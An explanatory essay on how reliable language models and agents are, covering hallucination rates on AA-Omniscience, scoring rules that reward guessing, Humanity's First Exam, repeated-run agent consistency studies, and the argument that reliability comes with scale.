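The hallucination rate is easy to misread because its denominator excludes correct answers. Suppose a model gets 60% of 1,000 questions right and has a hallucination rate of 11%. Of the 400 responses that aren't fully correct, 11%, or 44, are wrong. That is 4.4% of all responses, so the model's net score is 60 − 4.4 = 55.6. If it abstained on the other 356 questions, it gave 644 answers, of which 6.8% are wrong.

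A model that abstains is acting as its own checker. The hallucination rate is closer to a miss rate than to an error rate, because it measures how often the model answers wrongly when it should have abstained. The test does not separately count false alarms, where the model abstained but would have been right. These show up only as lower accuracy.

### A year of scores

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported at its launch in November that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The company has updated the results on its *AA-Omniscience* page ever since. The table shows the best result on each measure at five points in the following year.

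| Date | Lowest hallucination rate | Highest accuracy | Highest net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 26% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) | 39% (Grok 4) | 5 (Claude 4.1 Opus) |
| March 2026 | 25% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) | 56% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| April 2026 | 17% (Grok 4.20) | 57% (GPT-5.5) | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| September 2026 | 1% (MiniCPM5-1B) | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) |
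| November 2026 (version 1.1) | 4% (Gemini 4 Argon) | 68% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 54 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |

All three measures improved a great deal over the year, but on each date a different model led on each measure. The model with the fewest wrong answers among its failures was never the one that answered the most questions correctly.

A model can have a low hallucination rate while answering few questions correctly. The 1% rate in September belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model that declines to answer the vast majority of the questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026). Its hallucination rate and its net score of −1 together imply that it got at most about 1% of the questions right.

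Its larger relative MiniCPM5-2B attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% of all the questions right, as Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September. So about 70% of its answers were wrong, yet its hallucination rate was only 22%. A buyer who compared models on that rate alone would choose it over GPT-6 Astra, whose rate was 51%.

The last row of the table also comes from a different set of questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the new version, launched in October 2026, removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, so most models score lower than before. It has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The fall from 17% in April to 4% in November therefore isn't a like-for-like comparison. Memorised questions are unlikely to explain the fall, though, because Artificial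 Analysis publishes only some of the questions, and across 86 models the average scores on the public and private sets differed by only 0.2 points.

News reports don't always match the benchmark. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) cites data from 7 November, but on 1 November the benchmark's page listed hallucination rates of 11% for Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Voss may have confused the two Google models, or confused the hallucination rate with the share of all responses that were wrong, which Carbon's scores imply was about 4.5%.

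Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 first gave the model a hallucination rate of 4.2% and then, within hours, 2%. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives 51% on AA-Omniscience. Both companies found that Astra did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 9.4% in OpenAI's revised figures and 92% on AA-Omniscience. The improvement is therefore better established than any single rate, and none of these rates predicts how often a user will get a wrong answer to an ordinary question.

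### Whether more capable models make fewer factual errors

At launch, the models that did best on other tests were not the ones that hallucinated least, which suggests that errors do not fall simply because models become more capable. Jackson and colleagues compared the net score with a general index that combines ten tests of mathematics, coding, reasoning and other skills, and found that a high index score did not reliably predict a high net score. For example, the older Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than Kimi K2 Thinking, which was more capable in general.

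Among models whose size is public, larger ones were more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less. In the Llama 3.1 family, for example, the hallucination rate was 42% for the smallest model, 75% for the middle one and 51% for the largest.

In March 2026, Anthropic's models even showed the opposite of what the capability argument predicts:

| Model (with reasoning) | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all responses |
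|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (smallest) | 17% | 26% | 22% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 32% | 47% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (largest) | 46% | 60% | 32% |

Opus got almost three times as many questions right as Haiku, but it also gave more wrong answers. It still had the best net score of the three, because its right answers increased by more than its wrong ones.

Google's models are the best evidence that how often a model abstains can change separately from how much it knows. Gemini 3 Pro led the test soon after launch, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed this mainly to the model's accuracy. It answered 56% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 91%. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55% correctly with a hallucination rate of 50%. The share of all responses that were wrong fell from 40% to 22% with no gain in accuracy,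 so the improvement must have come almost entirely from abstaining more often or giving partial answers.

### When a newer model did worse

In April 2025, OpenAI published results for its reasoning models on PersonQA, its own set of questions about public figures. The newer model, o3, answered 59% of the questions correctly, compared with 47% for o1. But its hallucination rate was 33%, about twice o1's 16%. OpenAI said this was because o3 made more claims overall, and so more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones.

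Artificial Analysis later found the same pattern on its own questions, and newer models did not improve steadily. The figures below come from its page in March 2026.

| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 35% | 69% | 45% |
| o3 | 38% | 87% | 54% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 41% | 82% | 49% |
| GPT-5.1 (high effort) | 38% | 51% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 (extra-high effort) | 44% | 80% | 45% |

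GPT-5.1 gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-5, but GPT-5.2 lost most of that gain. Part of the reversal may come from the effort setting, which controls how long a model reasons before it answers. At medium effort, GPT-5.2 got 38% right and had a hallucination rate of 61%. Raising the effort to the top setting increased right answers by 6 percentage points and wrong answers by 7, so the extra reasoning led the model to answer more questions without making its answers more trustworthy.

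The pattern continued in 2026. When GPT-5.5 was released in April, Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that it had the highest accuracy but hallucinated more than the leading models. GPT-5.6 Sol's hallucination rate reached 92%. GPT-6 Astra then cut the rate to 51% and raised accuracy by 4 points. Because the rate rose and fell several times across releases, there is reason to test each new model instead of assuming that it makes fewer errors than the last.

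### Whether recent models have reversed an older trend

Before AA-Omniscience existed, Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported a similar problem in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They tested successive versions of OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA and the open model BLOOM on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and rearranging information. They classified each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant (the model didn't really answer).

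Larger models, and models with more training in following instructions, gave more correct answers. They also avoided far fewer questions, but gave wrong answers to many of the questions they no longer avoided. People who checked the responses often accepted wrong answers as right. The newest model in the study was GPT-4, so the results show how models developed up to 2023, not how current ones perform.

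The share of AA-Omniscience responses that are neither right nor wrong, which includes partial answers as well as abstentions, gives a rough idea of what has happened since. It fell from 20% for o1 to 8% for o3, which fits the older trend. Google has reversed that trend in its own models. Their share rose from 4% for Gemini 3 Pro to 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the November 2026 scores imply about 37% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

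The reversal does not hold for every model. Claude Fable 5.1, the most accurate model in November 2026, had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46. These figures imply that about 22% of its responses were wrong and only 10% were abstentions or partial answers. Its implied hallucination rate is about 69%, the same as o1's.

The best models have still improved a lot. Claude 4.1 Opus, which had the highest net score in November 2025, got 36% of the questions right and 31% wrong. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 4.5% wrong, even though Artificial Analysis had removed some of the easier questions. Abstention alone can explain the improvement in MiniCPM5-1B, but not this one, because the share of right answers rose substantially while the share of wrong answers fell roughly sevenfold.

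Gemini 4 Argon's 4% rate is less impressive than it looks. With that rate and 50% accuracy, it would have had a net score of 48 and placed in the top three. It didn't, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly and abstained or given partial answers on about half or more.

### Why models produce false facts

Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang explain where these errors come from in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the September 2025 paper behind the OpenAI post with the dissertation example. They start with the base model, which has learned to imitate a huge collection of text but hasn't yet been trained as an assistant. They show that such a model will generate false statements unless it can tell them from true ones.

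Suppose somebody tests the model on a mixture of statements, half of them valid ones from the training distribution and half drawn at random from the possible errors. The test accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. If this misclassifies a share $\text{err}_{\text{class}}$ of the statements, then the share of the model's own output that is wrong satisfies

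$$\text{err}_{\text{gen}} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{class}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid statements, and $\delta$ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from those of the training text. The factor of two arises because each possible error makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test. If the test accepts an error, the model generates that error with a probability above $1/|E|$, which is at least twice as much.

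A birthday shows how the formula works. For a person whose birthday the model never learned, one date is right and 364 are wrong (ignoring leap years). If the model gives every date the same probability, 1/365, none reaches the cut-off of 1/364, so the test rejects them all. The test therefore misclassifies the valid half of the mixture and classifies the rest correctly, for a misclassification rate of 50%. The formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is what random guessing would produce.

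Many facts, such as birthdays, cannot be worked out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues relate a model's error rate on these facts to how often each one appears in training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The reasoning comes from a method Alan Turing devised for estimating how much is missing from a sample. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 sightings, 20 of them of species seen only once, the chance that the next bird will be a species not yet on the list is about 20%. Similarly, when many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all.

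This limit applies to any training method and model size, so scale alone can't remove it. More training text would include some of the missing facts, but it would probably also mention new people and events only once. However, the limit assumes that the base model answers about as often as its training text does. Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a system can say "I don't know". It can also look the answer up, which AA-Omniscience doesn't allow.

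### Why grading rewards guessing

Developers could train a model to abstain when it is unsure, but the usual way of grading discourages this. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns more on average (0.05 points) than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

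OpenAI's post gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The company's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini higher, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, then a guess with probability $p$ of being right earns on average

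$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds $t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. The rule works only if the model's confidence is well calibrated, since a model that is 95% confident in its wrong answers will still give them.

AA-Omniscience's net score subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. The instructions encourage abstention but don't mention the threshold, so a model can't adjust to it as Kalai and colleagues recommend. Jackson and colleagues point out another weakness, which is that a model that abstained on every question would have scored 0 and ranked fourth out of the 36 models at launch.

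Artificial Analysis now also counts wrong answers in its overall index, which gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucinations. For a model with 60% accuracy and an 11% hallucination rate, an extra guess raises the expected score only if it is more than about 59% likely to be right. Developers who want a high ranking therefore have some reason to make such a model abstain when it is less sure than that, although the two components make up only 15% of the index.

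The best model for a user depends on the same trade-off. Claude Fable 5.1 gives about 9 more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. Fable is the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about half the benefit of a right one. A lawyer who might cite an invented case in court should prefer Carbon.

A good separate check can change that choice, because it makes it safer to use a model that knows more but abstains less. If a lookup caught 90% of each model's wrong answers and never rejected a right one, only about 2 more wrong answers per 100 questions would get through from Fable than from Carbon. Fable would then be the better choice unless the harm from a wrong answer were more than about five times the benefit of a right one.

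## Getting the same task right every time

An average error rate doesn't show whether a model that gets a question right once will get it right again, or when somebody words it differently. To find out, researchers repeat each task, vary it slightly and count how often every answer is right. Models score lower on this measure, even on questions that most people find easy.

### Humanity's First Exam

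Google DeepMind released a test of this kind, Humanity's First Exam, on 24 November 2026. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, the benchmark of very hard questions. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The test has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family consists of one original question and three variations, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Models answer without web search or code.

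*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) extends pass^k to whole families of questions. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers. The researchers collected six answers to each question, and there are 15 ways to pick four answers out of six. If one of the six is wrong, only five of those 15 picks contain no errors, so under the usual formula a single error lowers the question's pass^4 from 1 to one third.

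GPT-6.2 Astra solved every family at least once but scored 92.4%, the highest of the 18 models. The top five models averaged 85.8%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% and the weakest model scored 18.6%. The top five look almost perfect when judged on single answers, which they got right 96% to 98% of the time.

If Astra's errors were spread evenly over all the questions, a score of 92.4% would require a single-answer accuracy $x$ of

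$$x^{16} = 0.924, \qquad x \approx 0.995$$

But Faisal gives Astra's single-answer accuracy as 97.8%. If errors occurred independently at that rate, only 70% of families (0.978¹⁶) would have no mistakes. Astra's share of families without a mistake was much higher, so its errors must cluster in a few families.

A rough count shows that Astra's wrong answers cluster tightly. Astra gave 3,264 answers (544 questions, six times each), and about 72 of them (2.2%) were wrong. It lost 7.6% of the credit, equivalent to about ten families. That is roughly seven wrong answers for each lost family, out of 24 answers per family.

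Seven wrong answers could come mostly from one variation that Astra always gets wrong, or from occasional lapses on all four variations. A vote over repeated answers would correct most of the occasional lapses, but it wouldn't correct the repeated errors on the one variation.

### Vision errors and the choice of questions

Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. According to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026), 31% of all errors came from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% from miscounting objects. Images appear in 58% of the questions, so a question with an image produced about twice as many errors as one without.

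Kelly and colleagues also found that longer reasoning helped models far less with vision than with text and symbols. This would make sense if a model misreads the image at the start, because careful reasoning from a wrong count still gives a wrong answer.

People make mistakes on these questions too. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models' single-answer scores. The comparison is rough because the human figure may cover only the original questions, not the variations. Still, one person reading each answer once would not be a perfect check on this kind of work.

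Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says that leading models have made "significant progress" on the test over the past six months. Some of that progress may come from how the researchers chose the questions. In May and June 2026, they tried each candidate question four times on five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and kept it only if at least one model got it wrong at least once. The test therefore targets the weaknesses of those five models. A later model with different weaknesses would score higher even if it made just as many mistakes on everyday questions.

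The researchers also chose questions on which a failure would look absurd, a criterion they call "shock value". The exam is good evidence that leading models can fail easy questions they have already answered correctly. It can't show how often that happens in ordinary use, because the questions weren't a random sample of what people ask. With only 136 families, a difference of a few points between two models may be due to chance.

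### Repeating an agent's tasks

Humanity's First Exam covers only single questions. Rabanser and colleagues repeated whole tasks with agents, which can fail in more ways because they also use software tools. The final version of their paper, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released over 24 months.

The agents attempted each task five times. One set of tasks, GAIA, has 165 general assignments that involve browsing the web and working with files. The other has 26 of the original 50 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which another research group had found errors.

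The first measure, outcome consistency, is the average over $T$ tasks of

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat p_t - 1\right)^2$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if the runs split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. The airline agent that approved the same refund three times and denied it twice would score 0.04. An agent that succeeded or failed at random, with equal chances, would average 0.2, because five random runs sometimes agree by luck.

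The formula was corrected after readers found a mistake in an earlier preprint's calculation. Older consistency figures may therefore be out of date, including the range of 30% to 75% that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan reported for 14 models in *New Paper*.

Prompt robustness measures whether an agent still succeeds when its instructions are reworded without changing their meaning, for example from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan". The researchers had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways, then divided accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75.

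Two other measures use the agent's confidence ratings, which the researchers asked for after each task. Calibration is how closely the ratings match actual success rates, so a well-calibrated agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, is how well the ratings separate successes from failures.

An agent can be well calibrated and still be bad at telling its successes from its failures. If it succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence every time, its calibration is perfect, but a reviewer can't use those ratings to find the failures.

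### What improved over 24 months

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. So the stated confidence of recent agents is more accurate on average, but it isn't a dependable way to decide which of their outputs to check.

The newest leading models also broke fewer of the airline's rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. A language model judged whether the agents had broken a rule, so these counts may contain errors.

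Consistency hardly improved. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run, and even current models did not reliably do better on both sets of tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each run but in a different order.

Prompt robustness, the ability to handle a reworded request equally well, improved modestly in the latest models but still varied a great deal between them. Most agents coped well with tool failures and with changes to the format of their data.

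Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and a measure of confidence into an overall reliability score. The score rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely at all on GAIA. It leaves out rule violations, which were one of the areas that improved most. The researchers report those separately so that a good average can't hide a rare but severe failure. Part of the robustness score was also already near its maximum, so it had little room to rise.

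A more capable agent can score lower on consistency. Suppose an agent used to fail a difficult task on all five runs, and its successor succeeds on four. The successor is more useful, but consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.36. Consistency measures how predictable an agent is rather than how often it succeeds, so a flat trend in consistency doesn't mean that agents fail as often as they used to.

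The temperature settings may also make newer models look less consistent. The researchers set temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero where they could. Reasoning models don't offer this setting, so they ran with their defaults. Many newer models are reasoning models, so they may have run with more randomness than older ones. Even so, reasoning models were generally more reliable than comparable models without reasoning.

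The study used only two sets of tasks and a single software set-up for each, so it can't establish how reliable agents are in general. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. In their earlier data, a straight line through the reliability scores would reach 100% in about three years. They doubt that progress will follow a straight line, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%.

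### Why long tasks fail more often

A small failure rate per step becomes a large one for the whole task when the task has many steps. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the agent can't repair a mistake, the chance that all $n$ steps succeed is $p^n$.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
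| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Cutting the failure rate tenfold lets the agent complete about ten times as many steps with the same chance of success. Rojas warns that a model that answers single questions correctly 96% to 98% of the time can still fail most multi-step tasks. By this formula, it would be more likely to fail than succeed on tasks of 17 or more steps at 96% accuracy, and on tasks of 35 or more steps at 98%.

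Checking each step can have the same effect as using a better model. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time, and a checker catches 90% of the errors, raises no false alarms and makes the agent repeat any step it rejects. Only about 0.1% of the accepted steps are wrong, so the chance of completing 100 steps correctly rises from 37% to 90%. But this works only if the agent can redo the step, which it can't once it has sent money or deleted a file.

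ShellBench, a test of everyday tasks involving emails, calendars, receipts and chats, gives some idea of how well current agents handle work with several steps. The researchers ran each task three times under identical conditions. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says that GPT-6 Astra had the highest score but succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks.

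About 10% of the attempts that generally produced the right result still failed at least one safety requirement, so checking only the result would have missed those failures. Results also depended on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra did better than Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment called Pi, but worse in Claude Code. A developer who changes that software therefore needs to measure reliability again, even if the model stays the same.

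### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

Real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, applied the same reasoning to time. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with length measured in human time, as for METR's time horizons. If $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, the agent's chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

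$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

This works like radioactive decay. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The model also gives the horizon for any other success rate $q$:

$$T_q = T_{50}\,\log_2\frac{1}{q}$$

For $q$ = 80%, the logarithm is 0.32, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of it. People who need an agent to succeed nearly every time should therefore give it tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon.

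METR's older figures for Claude Opus 4.5 differ from what Ord's model predicts. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, from which Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR's own estimate of the 80% horizon was 27 minutes. For a 27-minute task, the formula predicts a failure rate of about 6%, but the rate on METR's curve is 20%.

The most likely explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty for the agent. Suppose the agent's half-life is 18 hours on 60% of tasks, which suit it, and only 29 minutes on the other 40%. Each kind of task follows Ord's formula exactly, but the mixture doesn't:

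| Length of task | Tasks that suit the agent | Other tasks | All tasks | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 98% | 52% | 80% | 94% |
| 289 minutes | 83% | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 hours | 68% | nearly 0% | 41% | 24% |

These shares and half-lives are invented, and other combinations would also fit METR's two figures. The example shows how an agent can fail often on short tasks and still complete many long ones. Unsuitable tasks cause most of the failures on short tasks, while nearly all the successes on long ones come from tasks that suit the agent.

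Other things could contribute to the gap. An agent that misunderstands its instructions will fail however short the task is, and one that can find and repair its mistakes will fail less often on long tasks than the formula predicts. Faulty tests on a few short tasks would also lower the 80% horizon. METR reads both horizons off a single fitted curve, so the shape it assumes for that curve affects the result.

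If tasks differ this much, a developer gains a lot by knowing which ones suit the agent. In the example, the 80% horizon would be almost six hours on the suitable tasks and about nine minutes on the others. The agent's own confidence could help sort them, but that requires good discrimination, which had not improved on GAIA. Alternatively, the developer could run a sample of each kind of task several times and record which kinds the agent completes consistently.

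### Random failures and repeated ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether failures become more random as models reason for longer or grow larger. They split a model's error into bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which changes:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

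The two agents that each succeed 60% of the time differ in their incoherence. A success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The consistent agent gets the same result on every run of a task, so its variance and incoherence are both zero. The erratic agent averages 0.6 on every task, which is 0.4 short of the target of 1. Its squared bias is 0.16 and its variance is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so its incoherence is 0.24 / (0.16 + 0.24), or 60%.

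The researchers tested reasoning models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, along with open models of several sizes. In all their experiments, failures became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning or acting. When a model happened to reason for longer than usual on a question, its incoherence rose sharply. Giving it a larger reasoning budget reduced incoherence only modestly.

Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions. On harder questions they were often no better, and in several experiments they were more incoherent. Hägele and colleagues conclude that scale alone is unlikely to eliminate incoherence. The models they tested are well behind today's best, so the pattern may have changed.

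A larger model can make fewer errors than a smaller one and still be more incoherent, meaning that a larger share of its error is random. If the larger model cuts squared bias from 0.20 to 0.05 and variance from 0.20 to 0.10, total error falls from 0.40 to 0.15, but the share due to variance rises from 50% to 67%.

Hägele and colleagues found that combining several answers reduced incoherence, as the theory predicts. The method is harder to use with agents that take real actions. A system can set the amount of a customer's refund by taking a vote across five runs, but it has to hold the payment until the vote is over.

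## The argument that reliability comes with scale

One response to results like these is that models will become reliable as they improve, so nobody needs to work on reliability separately or build checks that will soon be redundant. Rabanser and colleagues discuss this objection in an appendix to their paper.

A full version of the argument has four steps:

1. Newer models nearly solve tests that older ones failed.
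2. When a model makes mistakes in use, its developer can train the next version not to make them.
3. A model that is good enough to do a task can also learn to check its own work.
4. A model that is almost always right has too few failures left to be inconsistent.

The first step holds on many tests, including AA-Omniscience, where the top-scoring model's share of wrong answers fell about sevenfold in a year. The other three steps are less certain.

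### How much inconsistency a high score allows

The fourth step is partly true by definition. Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model with 100% accuracy is perfectly consistent, because it always succeeds. It is also perfectly calibrated if it always reports full confidence. They compare this with fairness, since a program that classifies every case correctly can't make more errors about one group of people than about another.

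The argument still has some force just below 100%. If a model's average success rate is $a$, and repeated attempts at a task are independent, the share of tasks on which all $k$ attempts succeed is limited to

$$a^k \;\le\; \text{pass}^k \;\le\; a$$

The lower limit applies if the model is equally likely to fail on every task, and the upper limit applies if it always fails on the same tasks.

| Average success rate | All 5 attempts succeed | All 100 attempts succeed |
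|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% to 60% | nearly 0% to 60% |
| 90% | 59% to 90% | nearly 0% to 90% |
| 99% | 95% to 99% | 37% to 99% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% to 99.9% | 90% to 99.9% |

Two models that both average 99% can differ by at most four percentage points in how often they succeed on all of five attempts. Over 100 attempts, the possible difference is 62 points. A person who uses the model for a task a few times can therefore ignore inconsistency at 99%, but a company that runs the same task all day can't.

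Rabanser and colleagues reply that current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic agent tasks. They expect this to continue for the foreseeable future, because researchers keep designing harder tests as models improve. A high average accuracy also holds only under the test's conditions, and a model may do much worse when the input changes slightly.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presents the same research to the US standards agency. It cites an engineering definition under which an item is reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. An average test score does not specify a period of use. The comment advises companies not to assume that a more capable model is more reliable.

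### Forecasts since 2023

In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then chief executive of Inflection AI, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Nieman Lab reports that several AI experts then discussed a bet on how long it would take to reduce AI falsehoods. Two months later, *Tech experts are starting to doubt…* (O'Brien, 2023), whose headline included the words "This isn't fixable", reported on people who expected the opposite.

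Neither forecast has been very accurate. In late 2025, most models still gave more wrong answers than right ones on AA-Omniscience. The benchmark's questions are difficult, so the results don't measure how often chatbots misled ordinary users, but errors had clearly not disappeared. They fell substantially over the following year, so the problem was at least partly fixable. Suleyman was right that errors would fall but too optimistic about when, although "largely eliminated" is too vague to score precisely.

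Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead AI work at Tesla, gave a slower forecast in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He described progress as a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. He said each further nine takes about the same amount of work, and estimated that Tesla's self-driving software had gained two or three nines during his roughly five years there.

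If one nine takes work $w$, the error rate after total work $W$ is

$$e = 10^{-W/w}$$

Under this rule, each unit of work cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten, so progress doesn't have to stop at any level of reliability. But the first unit brings the success rate to 90% and the second adds only 9 points, so an impressive demonstration may represent a small part of the work. A product that has to succeed 99.999% of the time takes five times as much work as a demonstration that succeeds 90% of the time.

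Wrong answers on AA-Omniscience fell from 31% to about 4.5% in one year, a gain of 0.84 of a nine. At that pace, the rate would reach 0.1% in about two more years. But part of the gain came from abstaining more often, which reduces errors without giving users the answers they wanted. Karpathy also based his rule of thumb on experience with self-driving cars, not chatbots.

### Why the last faults take so long to find

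Software engineers have long studied the second step of the argument, that developers remove faults as users find them. They use reliability growth models to predict how quickly a program's failure rate will fall. The simplest models assume that every fault is equally likely to cause a failure, which would mean that fixing half the faults halves the failure rate.

In *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products*, Adams (1984) found that about a third of the software faults in IBM's records were so rare that each would cause a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time. About 2% of the faults caused most of the failures that customers commonly met. Fixing that 2% improves reliability quickly but leaves many faults that are each too rare for ordinary testing to find.

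A short calculation shows why rare faults come to dominate. Suppose that a fault causes a failure on a share $\lambda$ of tasks, and that developers fix it as soon as it first appears. The chance that it is still there after $n$ tasks is about $e^{-\lambda n}$, so the failure rate it can be expected to contribute is

$$\lambda e^{-\lambda n}$$

After $n$ tasks, a fault that affects a fraction $\lambda$ of tasks is expected to contribute most to the remaining failures when $\lambda = 1/n$. After 1,000 tasks, for example, these are the faults that affect about one task in 1,000. Developers have probably already fixed the more common ones, and each rarer one causes few failures.

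Now suppose that a system has 20 faults that each affect one task in 100, another 20 that each affect one in 1,000, another 20 that each affect one in 10,000, and so on:

| Tasks completed | Expected failure rate | Faults fixed so far |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.4% | 15 |
| 1,000 | 0.94% | 35 |
| 10,000 | 0.094% | 55 |
| 100,000 | 0.0094% | 75 |

Each further nine of reliability takes 20 more fixes, which matches Karpathy's rule. But the developers need ten times as much use to find those 20 faults as they needed to find the previous 20. In Adams's data, rare faults outnumbered common ones, so each nine would take more fixes than the last.

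Popular chatbots have so many users that even rare faults soon appear, but developers can fix only the failures that somebody notices. If users notice one failure in ten, finding the same faults takes ten times as much use. If an error looks so much like correct output that nobody notices it, more use doesn't help. This step of the argument therefore depends on checking, although the argument's conclusion is that checking will be unnecessary.

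Developers also correct models differently from ordinary software. A programmer can usually fix one fault by changing a few lines of code, but further training changes the whole model. This may remove many related faults at once, but it may also create new ones.

### What training improves

Developers train models on many tasks that a program can mark, such as mathematics problems with known answers and code with tests. This training rewards any output the program accepts. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies may have trained deliberately for calibration and rule-following, which improved more than consistency, but can't confirm this because companies keep their methods secret. If they are right, developers can improve the qualities they measure, which is a weaker claim than that reliability comes with scale. Rabanser and colleagues also warn that developers could raise a reliability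 score without removing the failures behind it.

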